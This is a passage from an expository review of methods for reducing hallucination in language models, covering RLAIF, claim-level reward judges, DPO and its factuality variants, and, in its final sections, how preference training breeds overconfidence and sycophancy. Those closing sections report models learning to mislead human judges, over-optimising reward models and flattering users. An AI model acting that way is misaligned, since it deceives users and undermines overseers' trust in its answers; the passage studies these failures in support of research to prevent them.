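Constitutional AI also changed several things at once, so it could not show whether an AI judge is as good as a human one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared the two directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They used three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, holding helpful conversations and holding harmless ones. For each task, they trained one copy of Google's extra-small PaLM 2 on human preferences and another on the preferences of the large PaLM 2. For summaries and helpful conversations, the judge wrote out its reasoning about the two answers before giving a probability for each. For harmless conversations, it gave the probabilities directly. Models can favour an answer because of its position, so the researchers showed the judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

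Compared with the SFT model's summaries, human evaluators preferred RLAIF's 71% of the time and RLHF's 73% of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between RLAIF and RLHF was statistically significant. In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred RLAIF to RLHF 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on conversation. On the harmlessness task, they judged 88% of the RLAIF model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT.

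The judge agreed with human preferences on summaries 78% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other. This figure is slightly high because Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the human annotators had been confident. The extra-small model agreed with people 63% of the time, but training with it as the judge still produced summaries that evaluators preferred 68% of the time over the SFT model's.

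Lee and colleagues also noticed that RLHF summaries sometimes invented details where RLAIF summaries did not. One RLHF summary gave the author's age as 20, although the post neither stated nor implied it. An AI judge might catch such details more reliably than a hurried contractor, which would fit InstructGPT's tendency to make things up more often than its SFT version. But the difference between RLHF and RLAIF was not significant when evaluators ranked 70 pairs of summaries for accuracy, coverage and coherence without knowing which model wrote them. These errors also concern a supplied document, so the experiment doesn't show whether RLAIF makes a model more accurate about the world.

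### Checking one claim at a time

In both projects, the judge gives an overall preference. If it compares two biographies of 20 claims each, a lively one with three errors and a duller one with a single error, it may choose the lively one. Even if it chooses the other, its verdict doesn't show which claims were wrong. A claim-level judge checks each claim separately, as *HalluLens* does with long answers, so style has less influence on the result.

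*On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) introduces a training method based on this idea, called Reinforcement Learning for Hallucination (RLFH). The model being trained is also the judge. It answers a question, divides the answer into sentences and extracts the factual claims from each. If it wrote that Alan Turing was an American born in 1911, it would extract his nationality and his year of birth as two claims. Software then retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim, and the model labels the claim correct, hedged but correct, vague, hedged but wrong, or wrong. It uses "vague" for claims that the passages neither confirm nor refute. The model also rates how informative each claim is, from 1 to 5.

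Each claim receives a truthfulness reward

$$r_{\text{truth}} = \alpha\, f(k_{\text{truth}})\,|g(k_{\text{info}})|$$

where $k_{\text{truth}}$ is the label and $k_{\text{info}}$ the informativeness rating. The function $f$ is positive for correct claims and negative for false or unverifiable ones, and $g$ makes important claims count for more. This reward alone would encourage the model to say almost nothing, so each sentence also earns

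$$r_{\text{info}} = \beta \log\Bigl(\mu + \max\bigl(\epsilon, \textstyle\sum_i g(k^i_{\text{info}})\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Because of the logarithm, each additional claim in a sentence adds less reward than the last, and a sentence with no useful content loses points. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the two rewards, and $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ set the minimum. The truthfulness reward applies at the word where the claim ends, so the training signal falls on "1911" rather than on the whole answer. PPO then updates the model.

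Wen and colleagues trained two small open models on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles. They then tested the models on other HotpotQA questions, on a second question set called SQuADv2, and on requests for biographies. The table shows the average share of correct claims in an answer, as judged by a larger model, and how many biography requests each model answered.

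| Model | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies | Biography requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.2% | 77.7% | 48.7% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B with RLFH | 71.4% | 78.6% | 55.8% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.4% | 81.3% | 46.7% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B with RLFH | 65.1% | 83.0% | 52.3% | 59% |

HotpotQA questions can't have taught the models many of the facts in the biographies, so the training probably changed which claims they made. Some of the improvement came from caution. In Qwen's biographies, the average number of wrong claims fell from 23.1 to 15.5, but correct claims also fell, from 20.9 to 17.5, and the model declined many more requests. Llama lost almost no correct claims. After training, over 40% of the claims in both models' biographies were still not correct. The gains might also be smaller under an independent check, because the test closely resembles the reward. In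 both, a model extracts claims and checks them against reference text.

To test how much it matters that each claim gets its own reward, Wen and colleagues also added up the claim scores and gave the model a single reward for the whole answer. This raised Llama's average accuracy over the three tests from 63.9% to only 64.7%, compared with 68.6% when each claim was rewarded separately. They also tried other judges. With DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Llama's average accuracy rose to 66.3%, but the average number of correct claims per biography fell from 17.6 to 5.7. FactTune and FLAME, which a later section covers, instead use factuality scores to build preference pairs for DPO.

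Models that describe images allow a more direct comparison of human and AI judges. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) asked people to correct the wrong parts of about 1,400 answers, then trained a model on the original and corrected versions with a variant of DPO. Together with other changes to the training, this reduced the share of answers with errors about objects from 33.6% to 21.9%. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the people with an open model that turned each claim into a yes-or-no question about the image, such as whether a clock reads 11:20. The share of image descriptions that mentioned objects not in the picture fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, though human evaluators still found some kind of error in 44.5% of answers, down from 67.1%. In a smaller experiment, the same judge gave each answer one overall score instead. People agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting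 preference pairs, compared with 96.7% of the claim-level pairs. Training on the overall scores produced almost no improvement, with invented objects in 53.1% of descriptions, compared with 20.6% after training on the claim-level pairs.

### Errors that the judge shares

The image judge had access to the picture, and RLFH's judge had access to Wikipedia. A judge without sources has only what it learned in training, often from much the same web text as the model it is judging. If both learned the myth that Walt Disney's frozen body lies under Disneyland, the judge will reward answers that repeat it.

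Collecting more comparisons does not correct an AI judge's consistent errors. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025), an overview of training methods, describes AI feedback as "low-noise, high-bias" and human feedback as the reverse. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if contractors prefer the true account, that Disney was cremated, 70% of the time, a reward model with enough data will score it $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$ points higher than the myth. Training then pushes towards the truth even though 30% of the verdicts were wrong. If an AI judge consistently gives the myth a 90% probability of being the better answer, the reward model will score the truth about 2.2 points lower, and more comparisons will only make that estimate more precise. The overview also cites a 2024 finding by Li and colleagues that basic RLAIF made models more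 harmless but sometimes less correct, which led them to combine AI and human feedback.

A judge that knows no more than the model it trains can still be useful. Calderon and colleagues found that models often fail to recall facts they have stored, and recognising an answer may be easier than producing it. A model that answers "The Stone Roses" to the Boardwalk question might choose "Oasis" when it sees both. Such a judge doesn't help with facts that neither model has learned, such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

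Judges may also favour long, detailed answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the RLAIF and RLHF models both wrote longer answers than the SFT model, which suggests that the AI preferences rewarded length much as the human ones did. Both models still beat SFT after the researchers controlled for length, but on another dataset neither method produced a meaningful improvement after the same control. Length matters for hallucination because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has a 60% chance of containing no errors, and one with 30 claims has a 21% chance. To avoid teaching a preference for length, the RLAIF-V researchers filtered their pairs until the preferred and rejected answers differed in length by less than one word on average.

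### Can better judges solve the problem?

Retrieval is the most direct remedy for missing knowledge, because the model can read the relevant facts instead of recalling them. This probably explains why RLFH worked with the model as its own judge. Llama did slightly better judging itself than with any outside judge, and Qwen did about as well as with the best outside judge. A later section covers retrieval in rewards for reasoning models.

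The sources have to cover the claim, though. When Yu and colleagues tested RLHF-V, they found that GPT-4 could not reliably detect hallucinations on one benchmark because the benchmark's written descriptions of the images were incomplete, so they used human evaluators instead. A judge that treats every unsupported claim as false would also train a model to withhold facts that are missing from the judge's sources.

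Using judges from different developers should reduce the random mistakes they share, but it helps less with misconceptions, because the judges may all have learned the same myths. Bai and colleagues found that varying the principle from one comparison to the next made their reward model more robust. But when Lee and colleagues sampled several lines of reasoning from the same judge and averaged its verdicts, agreement with people fell. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) proposes a separate reward model for each principle. This could stop friendliness from compensating for inaccuracy, but the judge would still need a way to recognise accurate answers.

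A judge that searches the web also has to decide which sources to trust. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace message threads in which four sources gave conflicting estimates of a number, such as a customer retention rate. In some threads, an analyst supported a dissenting estimate with an impossible statistic, such as a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% from a sample of 2,400, which should give an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide.

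Pradhan and Goley measured how far each model's estimate moved from the other sources' average towards the analyst's. Adding an impossible statistic to the analyst's message had about 74% of the effect of adding a valid one. Sometimes the models flagged the problem but still moved towards the analyst's estimate. In one thread, the other sources suggested about 82% and the analyst 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow, then estimated 52–55%, at least 80% of the way to the analyst's figure.

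The experiment is only indirect evidence about AI judges, because the models were weighing sources rather than grading answers. It does offer some support for checking claims separately, since the models identified the impossible interval at least 95% of the time when they reviewed the analyst's claim on its own. However, they also criticised every valid claim, and a judge that did this in training would penalise true statements. No model identified a subtler flaw, a p-value too small for the design of a marketing study, more than 23% of the time.

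Better instructions helped only some of the models. Pradhan and Goley gave them a checklist of the exact statistical errors to look for and concluded that it produced general scepticism, because models that relied less on the impossible statistics also relied less on the valid ones. That conclusion seems slightly too strong for GPT-5.4. On a scale where 1 means adopting the analyst's estimate completely, its reliance on the analyst fell by 0.22 when the statistics were impossible and by only 0.04 when they were valid. But a developer writing instructions for a judge would not normally know in advance which errors to list.

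## Direct preference optimisation for factual accuracy, from 2023

Most of the methods described so far take two laborious steps to train a model on a judge's verdicts. Developers fit a reward model to the verdicts, and the language model then repeatedly writes new answers for the reward model to score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to skip both steps in *Direct Preference Optimization*. They tested their method on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, but didn't test whether it makes models more accurate. Later that year, several of the same researchers used it to reduce hallucination.

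### From a reward to a loss

DPO has the same aim as RLHF, which is to earn a high reward without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the SFT model. The section on human feedback gave a formula for the model $\pi^*$ that best meets this aim. Rafailov and colleagues took logarithms and rearranged it to isolate $r(x,y)$, the reward for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

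Here $\beta$ is again the weight of the KL penalty. $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1, is a sum over every possible answer and therefore impractical to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both answers have the same prompt, so the term containing $Z(x)$ cancels. With the model in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of the ideal model $\pi^*$, all that remains is how far training has shifted the log-probability of each answer:

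$$d_\theta(x,y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The DPO loss compares the shift for the preferred answer, $y_w$, with the shift for the rejected one, $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\, d_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\, d_\theta(x,y_l)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The average is over a fixed set of preference pairs, and $\sigma$ is the same logistic function as before. The language model can compute every remaining term itself.

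Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 3, relative to the reference model. The preferred answer is then about seven times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin, the quantity inside $\sigma$, has risen from 0 to 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. This gives the judge's actual verdict a probability of 62% and reduces the loss from 0.69 to about 0.47. The pair now has less influence on further training, because DPO weights each pair by the probability the model still gives to the wrong verdict, here 38%. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

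The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers. If both had become less likely, the preferred one by 1 and the rejected one by 6, the margin would still be 0.5. DPO can therefore teach a model to avoid a bad answer without making the good one more likely. The loss also keeps falling as the margin widens, which affects confidence, as the next section explains. As in RLHF, truth affects the loss only through the choice of pairs.

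### Ranking answers by their claims

Collecting those preference pairs by hand would be expensive. Professional fact-checkers take about nine minutes to check one biography, according to figures cited in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). The paper's own method, FactTune, needs no human labels.

Tian and colleagues started with small Llama models from Meta and prompts such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft". They sampled ten answers about each person and scored them with a procedure called FActScore, in which GPT-3.5 split each answer into separate claims, a smaller model checked each claim against Wikipedia, and the score was the share of claims supported. Whenever two answers about the same person had different scores, the higher-scoring one became the preferred answer. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the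 training set supplied up to 13,320 pairs. The researchers fine-tuned each model on the sampled answers and then ran DPO on the pairs. They did the same with questions about 150 common medical conditions.

A second version of FactTune scores claims by the model's own consistency instead of using Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and the model answers it 20 times. If 19 of the answers are "cello", the claim scores 0.95. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues (2025) point out in *Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* that the content of the claim has no effect on the score. A biography that calls Yo-Yo Ma a flautist would also get 0.95 for that claim. This version therefore favours answers that stick to subjects the model is sure about, whether or not they get those subjects right.

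The table gives the average number of right and wrong claims per answer for Llama 2 7B. Meta trained the chat version with RLHF.

| Llama 2 7B | Biographies, right / wrong | Share right | Medical, right / wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| Meta's chat version | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
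| FactTune, consistency | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

Tian and colleagues report that FactTune reduced the error rate by 58% for biographies and 40% for medical questions. Those figures compare the Wikipedia version with Meta's chat model, which had different post-training and wasn't specialised in either task. The SFT model is a better baseline because FactTune started from it. Against that model, the reductions work out to 65% and 41%. With the older Llama 1, they are 56% and 21%. FactTune also beat two methods that intervene while a model generates text instead of retraining it.

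FactTune will probably help less when applied to a finished chatbot. When Tian and colleagues used it on Meta's chat model, the share of correct claims rose from 74.8% to 83.1% for biographies and from 63.6% to 68.2% for medical questions, reducing the error rates by about a third and an eighth respectively.

Tian and colleagues used FActScore both to train these models and to evaluate them, so the models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. To check for this, they gave human evaluators the relevant Wikipedia articles. For Llama 1, the evaluators rated 58% of the SFT model's biographical claims as correct and 85% of FactTune's, so most of the gain seems real. However, the test covered only 59 people and 50 medical conditions. FactTune's answers were also less conversational.

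Chen and colleagues' method, ACPO, uses no outside help. It samples 30 answers to a question and groups similar sentences. A sentence gains a point if its group has at least two members and loses a point if it stands alone. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair. In three of four comparisons, Llama 3 8B and Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini trained this way beat versions trained with FactAlign, which checks claims against Wikipedia. This training adds no new facts, so any improvement has to come from better use of what the model already stores.

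### How better examples make a model worse

Fine-tuning a model on more accurate answers than it can write unaided does not necessarily make it more accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested this with Llama 2 7B in *FLAME*. When the model could retrieve documents, 55% of the claims in its biographies were correct, compared with 39% without retrieval. But after fine-tuning on the retrieval-aided biographies, only 36% of its claims were correct, compared with 38% after fine-tuning on its own unaided ones.

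DPO made the contrast much larger. When the preferred answers were biographies written with retrieval and the rejected answers were written without it, the share of correct claims fell to 23.5%, and the average biography contained 35 errors. When Lin, Gao and colleagues instead used FActScore to choose both answers from the model's own unaided output, the share rose to 41.6%. They suggest that the retrieved material taught the model to state things it didn't know.

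Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, saw much the same thing with the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model a reference document when it wrote the preferred answers but not when it wrote the rejected ones. After training, it wrote more than twice as many sentences as before, and the share of correct ones fell from 49% to 39%. Gu and colleagues suspect that the mismatch between the two prompts caused the drop. The extra length suggests that the model learned to be more detailed.

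Ordinary post-training can make a model less accurate. Lin, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 prompts with human-written answers, then ran DPO on pairs of answers that the model itself had judged on how well they followed instructions. Both stages made its biographies less accurate. The human answers probably contained facts the model had never learned. The model's judgements favoured longer and more detailed answers, and after DPO its biographies were 22% longer and contained about eight more errors each.

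FLAME changes both the SFT and DPO stages, but only for prompts that call for facts. The model itself classifies the prompts, counting a request for a brief history of coffee as factual but not a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. In the SFT stage, FLAME replaces the human answers to factual prompts with answers sampled from the base model, so the model is less likely to see unfamiliar facts. In the DPO stage, it adds preference pairs based on accuracy. The model writes several answers to each factual prompt, a checker with access to retrieved text computes the share of correct claims in each, and the answers with the highest and lowest shares form a pair. FLAME discards the pair if the two answers differ too much in how well they follow instructions.

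The table shows results for biographies of 183 people. The win rate is the share of general prompts on which a GPT-4 judge preferred a model's answer to one from the model trained with ordinary SFT and DPO.

| Llama 2 70B | Right | Wrong | Share right | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, shown example biographies | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | not tested |
| Ordinary SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
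| Ordinary SFT and DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50% |
| Ordinary SFT, DPO on accuracy only | 19.8 | 23.9 | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| FLAME, SFT only | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| FLAME, both stages | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Meta's chat version | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% | 66.2% |

FLAME's biographies are 5.6 points more accurate than those from ordinary post-training, and its answers to general prompts are about as good. But ordinary post-training had lowered accuracy to almost 11 points below the base model's, so FLAME recovers only about half the loss. FLAME's DPO stage slightly lowers accuracy compared with its SFT stage but makes answers to general prompts much better. One could defend this trade-off, since the final model also states ten more correct facts per biography than the base model.

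Ordinary DPO was harmful on some tests, but on factual questions from AlpacaEval, a set of general prompts, it raised the share of correct claims from 39% to 42%. The answers also grew longer and contained more errors.

Such percentages depend heavily on the test. Meta's 7B chat model got 75% of its biographical claims right in Tian and colleagues' experiment, while the much larger 70B version got 33% right in Lin, Gao and colleagues' experiment. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people. Lin, Gao and colleagues used a list that also includes obscure people, such as the actress Marianne McAndrew. When asked about her, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed answer with many errors, while the model trained for accuracy wrote a shorter answer.

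### Answers that are partly right

Both FactTune and FLAME rank whole answers, and even the better answer in a pair usually contains errors. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_i \log \frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x, s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i\mid x, s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1})}$$

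where $s_i$ is the $i$-th sentence. Suppose the preferred answer has eight correct sentences out of ten and the rejected one has four. DPO then raises the probability of two false sentences and lowers that of four true ones. Mask-DPO, the method that Gu and colleagues propose, drops those six sentences from the sums. The model learns only from the eight true sentences of the preferred answer and the six false ones of the rejected answer.

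Gu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 8,000 questions and tested it on 177 questions on other topics. The ANAH-v2 model marked each sentence as right or wrong. The share of correct sentences rose from 49.2% to 77.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary DPO on the same data and 56.8% for FactTune. Llama 3.1 70B, without this training, scored 53.4%.

ANAH-v2 had also chosen the training pairs, so Gu and colleagues repeated the test with FActScore. The share of correct claims then rose only from 19.4% to 25.6%, compared with 23.4% for ordinary DPO and 22.7% for FactTune. The methods ranked in the same order as before, and Gu and colleagues conclude that the model did not seriously exploit the evaluator. That conclusion is reasonable given the ranking, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the evaluator. Errors fell by more than half according to ANAH-v2, but from 81% of claims to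 74% with FActScore.

Preference labels sometimes favour a false answer over a true one. A person comparing two answers about the capital of Australia may choose "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" over a bare "Canberra". Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, address this with F-DPO. They had GPT-4o-mini label every answer in a large public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one factual, F-DPO reverses the preference.

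It also changes the loss for pairs in which exactly one answer is factual, by subtracting a constant $\lambda$ from the gap in log-probability:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is the gap, which was 2 + 3 = 5 in the earlier example, and $\Delta h$ is 1 for these pairs and 0 for all others. Chaduvula and colleagues recommend $\lambda = 100$. With $\beta$ still at 0.1, the loss in that example would be 9.5 instead of 0.47, and the pair would keep its full influence on training until the gap approached 100, so accuracy takes priority over everything else in the preferences. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, had a hallucination rate of 8.0% after ordinary DPO. Swapping alone reduced it to 3.6%, the constant alone to 3.2%, and both together to 0.8%.

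F-DPO achieved its largest absolute drop in hallucination rate on Qwen3-8B, from 42.4% before training to 8.4%, compared with 30.2% under ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO raised the rate in five of the seven models, which agrees with the FLAME results. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven, but Gemma-2-2B's rate still rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6%.

The Qwen3-8B figure warrants caution for three reasons. Chaduvula and colleagues compared F-DPO only with ordinary DPO and the untrained models, so their results don't show whether it is better than FactTune, FLAME or Mask-DPO. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training data. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and graded the test answers, and although its grades correlated well with human grades on a sample (0.8), a model could still have learned to match its biases.

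The grading is also coarse. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer's factuality from 0 to 10, and only scores below 5 counted as hallucinations, so an answer with a few wrong details could pass. In one test, a user asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The judge gave a compliant answer 1 for factuality because it promoted illegal acts, and gave a partial refusal 9. Some of the reduction in hallucinations may therefore reflect better behaviour on harmful requests. The judge also rated 49% of Qwen3-8B's answers as inadequate in helpfulness before training. F-DPO reduced that to 12%, so the model probably improved in general and not just in accuracy.

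### More facts or fewer claims

The share of correct claims can rise because a model makes more correct claims or fewer incorrect ones. The table shows these counts separately for biographies. The FLAME row compares FLAME with ordinary SFT and DPO, and the other rows compare a model before and after DPO training. Gu and colleagues ran FactTune on Llama 3.1 for their comparison. The ACPO counts are estimates, calculated from the average number of claims and the share that were correct.

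| Training | Right claims | Wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactTune, Wikipedia, Llama 2 7B | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | 70% → 90% |
| FactTune, consistency, Llama 2 7B | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | 70% → 85% |
| FactTune, Wikipedia, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 15.9 | 31.6 → 24.0 | 30% → 38% |
| Mask-DPO, Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 → 12.2 | 31.6 → 15.2 | 30% → 39% |
| FLAME, Llama 2 70B | 24.6 → 25.9 | 35.0 → 28.5 | 42% → 48% |
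| ACPO, Llama 3 8B | 34 → 39 | 27 → 29 | 56% → 58% |
| ACPO, Phi-3 Mini | 37 → 35 | 52 → 32 | 42% → 52% |

Most of the improvement comes from making fewer false claims. Even in the first row, where the model also gained five correct claims, the drop in errors alone would have raised the share of correct claims from 70% to 86%. Larger drops in errors often came with fewer correct claims. Mask-DPO and FactTune have almost the same percentage on Llama 3.1, but Mask-DPO's biographies contain about a quarter fewer facts.

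In shortening the biographies, Mask-DPO removed 52% of the wrong claims but only 28% of the right ones. Dropping claims at random would have removed the same proportion of each and left accuracy at 30%, so the model can evidently identify doubtful claims to some extent, though not very well. A reader who plans to check everything may prefer the longer biography, while one who will take it on trust is better off with about half the errors.

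The formula for ranking answers affects the balance between accuracy and detail. FactTune, FLAME and Mask-DPO all use the proportion of claims that are correct, so an answer with four correct claims out of five scores the same as one with 40 out of 50. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a reproduction of five training methods, describes one that instead divides the number of correct claims by the total plus one. The short answer then scores 67% and the long one 78%, so training favours longer answers when accuracy is equal.

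ACPO's opposite effects on its two models probably have a similar cause. ACPO adds up points over the whole answer, so a longer answer scores higher if most of its sentences recur in other samples and lower if they don't. Llama 3's samples agreed with each other more often than Phi-3's, so Llama 3 learned to write longer answers and Phi-3 learned to write shorter ones.

Counting correct claims misses some of what readers want. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), SFT followed by DPO raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by an average of 22.8 points over six datasets, and the answers were at least as detailed as before on four of them. But they won only 37.8% of comparisons with the original model's answers, so they must have become worse in some other respect, perhaps relevance or organisation. A later section covers the paper's alternative, online reinforcement learning. FLAME's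 results suggest a simpler remedy, keeping ordinary preference pairs in the training data. When Lin, Gao and colleagues trained on accuracy alone, the model won 40.8% of comparisons with the ordinary DPO model. Combining both kinds of pairs raised this to 51.7%, but lowered the share of correct claims in biographies from 47.1% to 44.9%.

### Transfer to new topics

FactTune improved accuracy in biographies of people who were not in its training data, and Mask-DPO did the same for questions on new topics. These are fairly easy tests, though, because the models had already been trained on the same kind of task.

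Gains are harder to carry over to a different task. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) reports an experiment that trained Llama 3 8B on pairs of biographies, using several variants of preference training. Nearly all the variants improved biographies of other people, but nearly all did poorly on open-ended questions from other fields, questions with false premises and short questions about particular entities. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, cite earlier findings that preference training makes models less helpful outside their training domain. In their own experiments on summaries, helpfulness and safety, the size of the problem varied with the training objective.

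Varied training data seem to help. FLAME used a wide range of prompts and improved accuracy on all three of its factual tests, by between 5.6 and 7.1 points over ordinary post-training. Gu and colleagues tested the effect of variety by training Mask-DPO on two different selections, each a third of their data. The share of the model's sentences that were correct rose from 65.0% with three questions on each of 894 topics to 69.0% with one question on each of 2,682 topics. Mask-DPO also transferred from these questions to biographies, but with the loss of correct claims already described.

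Gu and colleagues think that a model stores topics in a kind of network, and that training on one topic also corrects its neighbours. To test this, they used Llama's internal representations to split the training topics into those near the test topics and those far from them. Training on the near topics gave 73.4% correct sentences and training on the far ones 68.9%, while two random halves differed by only 0.6 points. With InternLM2, the difference between near and far topics was 2.4 points. This is decent evidence that closeness matters, but a model trained only on far topics still improved by about 20 points, so most of the benefit seems to be general. A model that learned to leave out doubtful claims would show the same pattern, even if what it stores had not changed.

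Gu and colleagues' second argument is that training changes the stored knowledge itself. If it only made good answers more frequent, the untrained model should eventually catch up as more answers are sampled and the best is kept. They report that it does not. The trained model led by 23 points with one sample and still led by 13, at 94% to 81%, with the best of 256. But the lead did shrink, contrary to their description, and the best answers were picked by the same judge that had shaped the training. A model that had only become more selective could plausibly keep a lead like this.

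F-DPO gives mixed results on new tests. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions with a single correct answer, Qwen2.5-14B improved from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered its score to 47.2%. The shortcuts in that format make the gain hard to interpret, especially for a model trained to reject plausible falsehoods written by another model. On AlpacaEval, most models barely changed because their hallucination rates were already low by the same lenient measure. Qwen3-8B's rate, which had fallen fivefold on the original test, rose from 1.7% to 3.0%. That increase is only about ten answers out of 805 and could be chance, but the earlier reduction did not carry over.

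## How preference training produces confident and agreeable errors

Judges choose the answer that looks better to them, and a false answer can look better than a true one. Suppose judges notice 70% of false answers when the wording is hesitant, but only 40% when it is fluent and detailed. A model can then get more reward by being right more often or by making its errors harder to notice. When asked for a fact it never learned, such as Adam Kalai's birthday, it can only make its errors harder to notice.

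Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish whether an answer is correct, whether a person with limited time approves of it, and how a reward model fitted to such approvals scores it. RLHF directly raises only the reward model's score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied what happens when training pushes that score too far. They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's scores rose at first and then fell. The language model mostly finds better answers early in training, but increasingly finds answers that the reward model overrates as training continues.

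### Confidence without knowledge

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave an early sign of the problem in 2023, when it reported that the model's calibration was much worse after RLHF. Lost knowledge is an unlikely cause, because the model's average score on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams barely changed, from 73.7% before RLHF to 74.0% after, although scores on individual exams moved both up and down. If accuracy was equally stable on the questions used to test calibration, RLHF mainly changed the model's confidence.

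The training objectives may explain why. Cross-entropy, the loss in pre-training and SFT, is a proper loss, meaning that a model minimises it by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs. The RLHF objective lacks this property. In the earlier Walt Disney example, a reward advantage of only 0.1 multiplied the odds between two answers by about 148 at the optimum. Suppose the SFT model is asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, and gives the correct answer, Oasis, a probability of 60% and The Stone Roses 40%. The same reward advantage would raise Oasis to 99.6% if the reward model favoured it, or The Stone Roses to 99.0% if the reward model favoured that answer instead. Actual training stops short of this optimum, but it can still turn a doubtful guess into a near certainty, whether the guess is right or wrong.

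*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) found a matching pattern in three checkpoints of the open model Mistral-7B. The DPO checkpoint was significantly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT checkpoints, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated.

Other evidence suggests that the damage occurs before RLHF. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that SFT on instructions made calibration much worse, and that three passes through the training data with RLHF had no significant further effect. The two results may be compatible, because RLHF can do less further damage to calibration if SFT has already made a model badly overconfident. The SFT data in the 2023 experiment came from Alpaca, a set of model-written answers, and the paper reports that poorly distributed synthetic data does extra harm.

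The chat format may contribute too. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a finding by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

### Agreement as a route to approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they seem to want to hear at the expense of accuracy. If a user writes "I'm fairly sure The Stone Roses played their first gig at the Boardwalk, right?", a sycophantic model agrees, even if it would have answered "Oasis" when asked which band played its first gig there.

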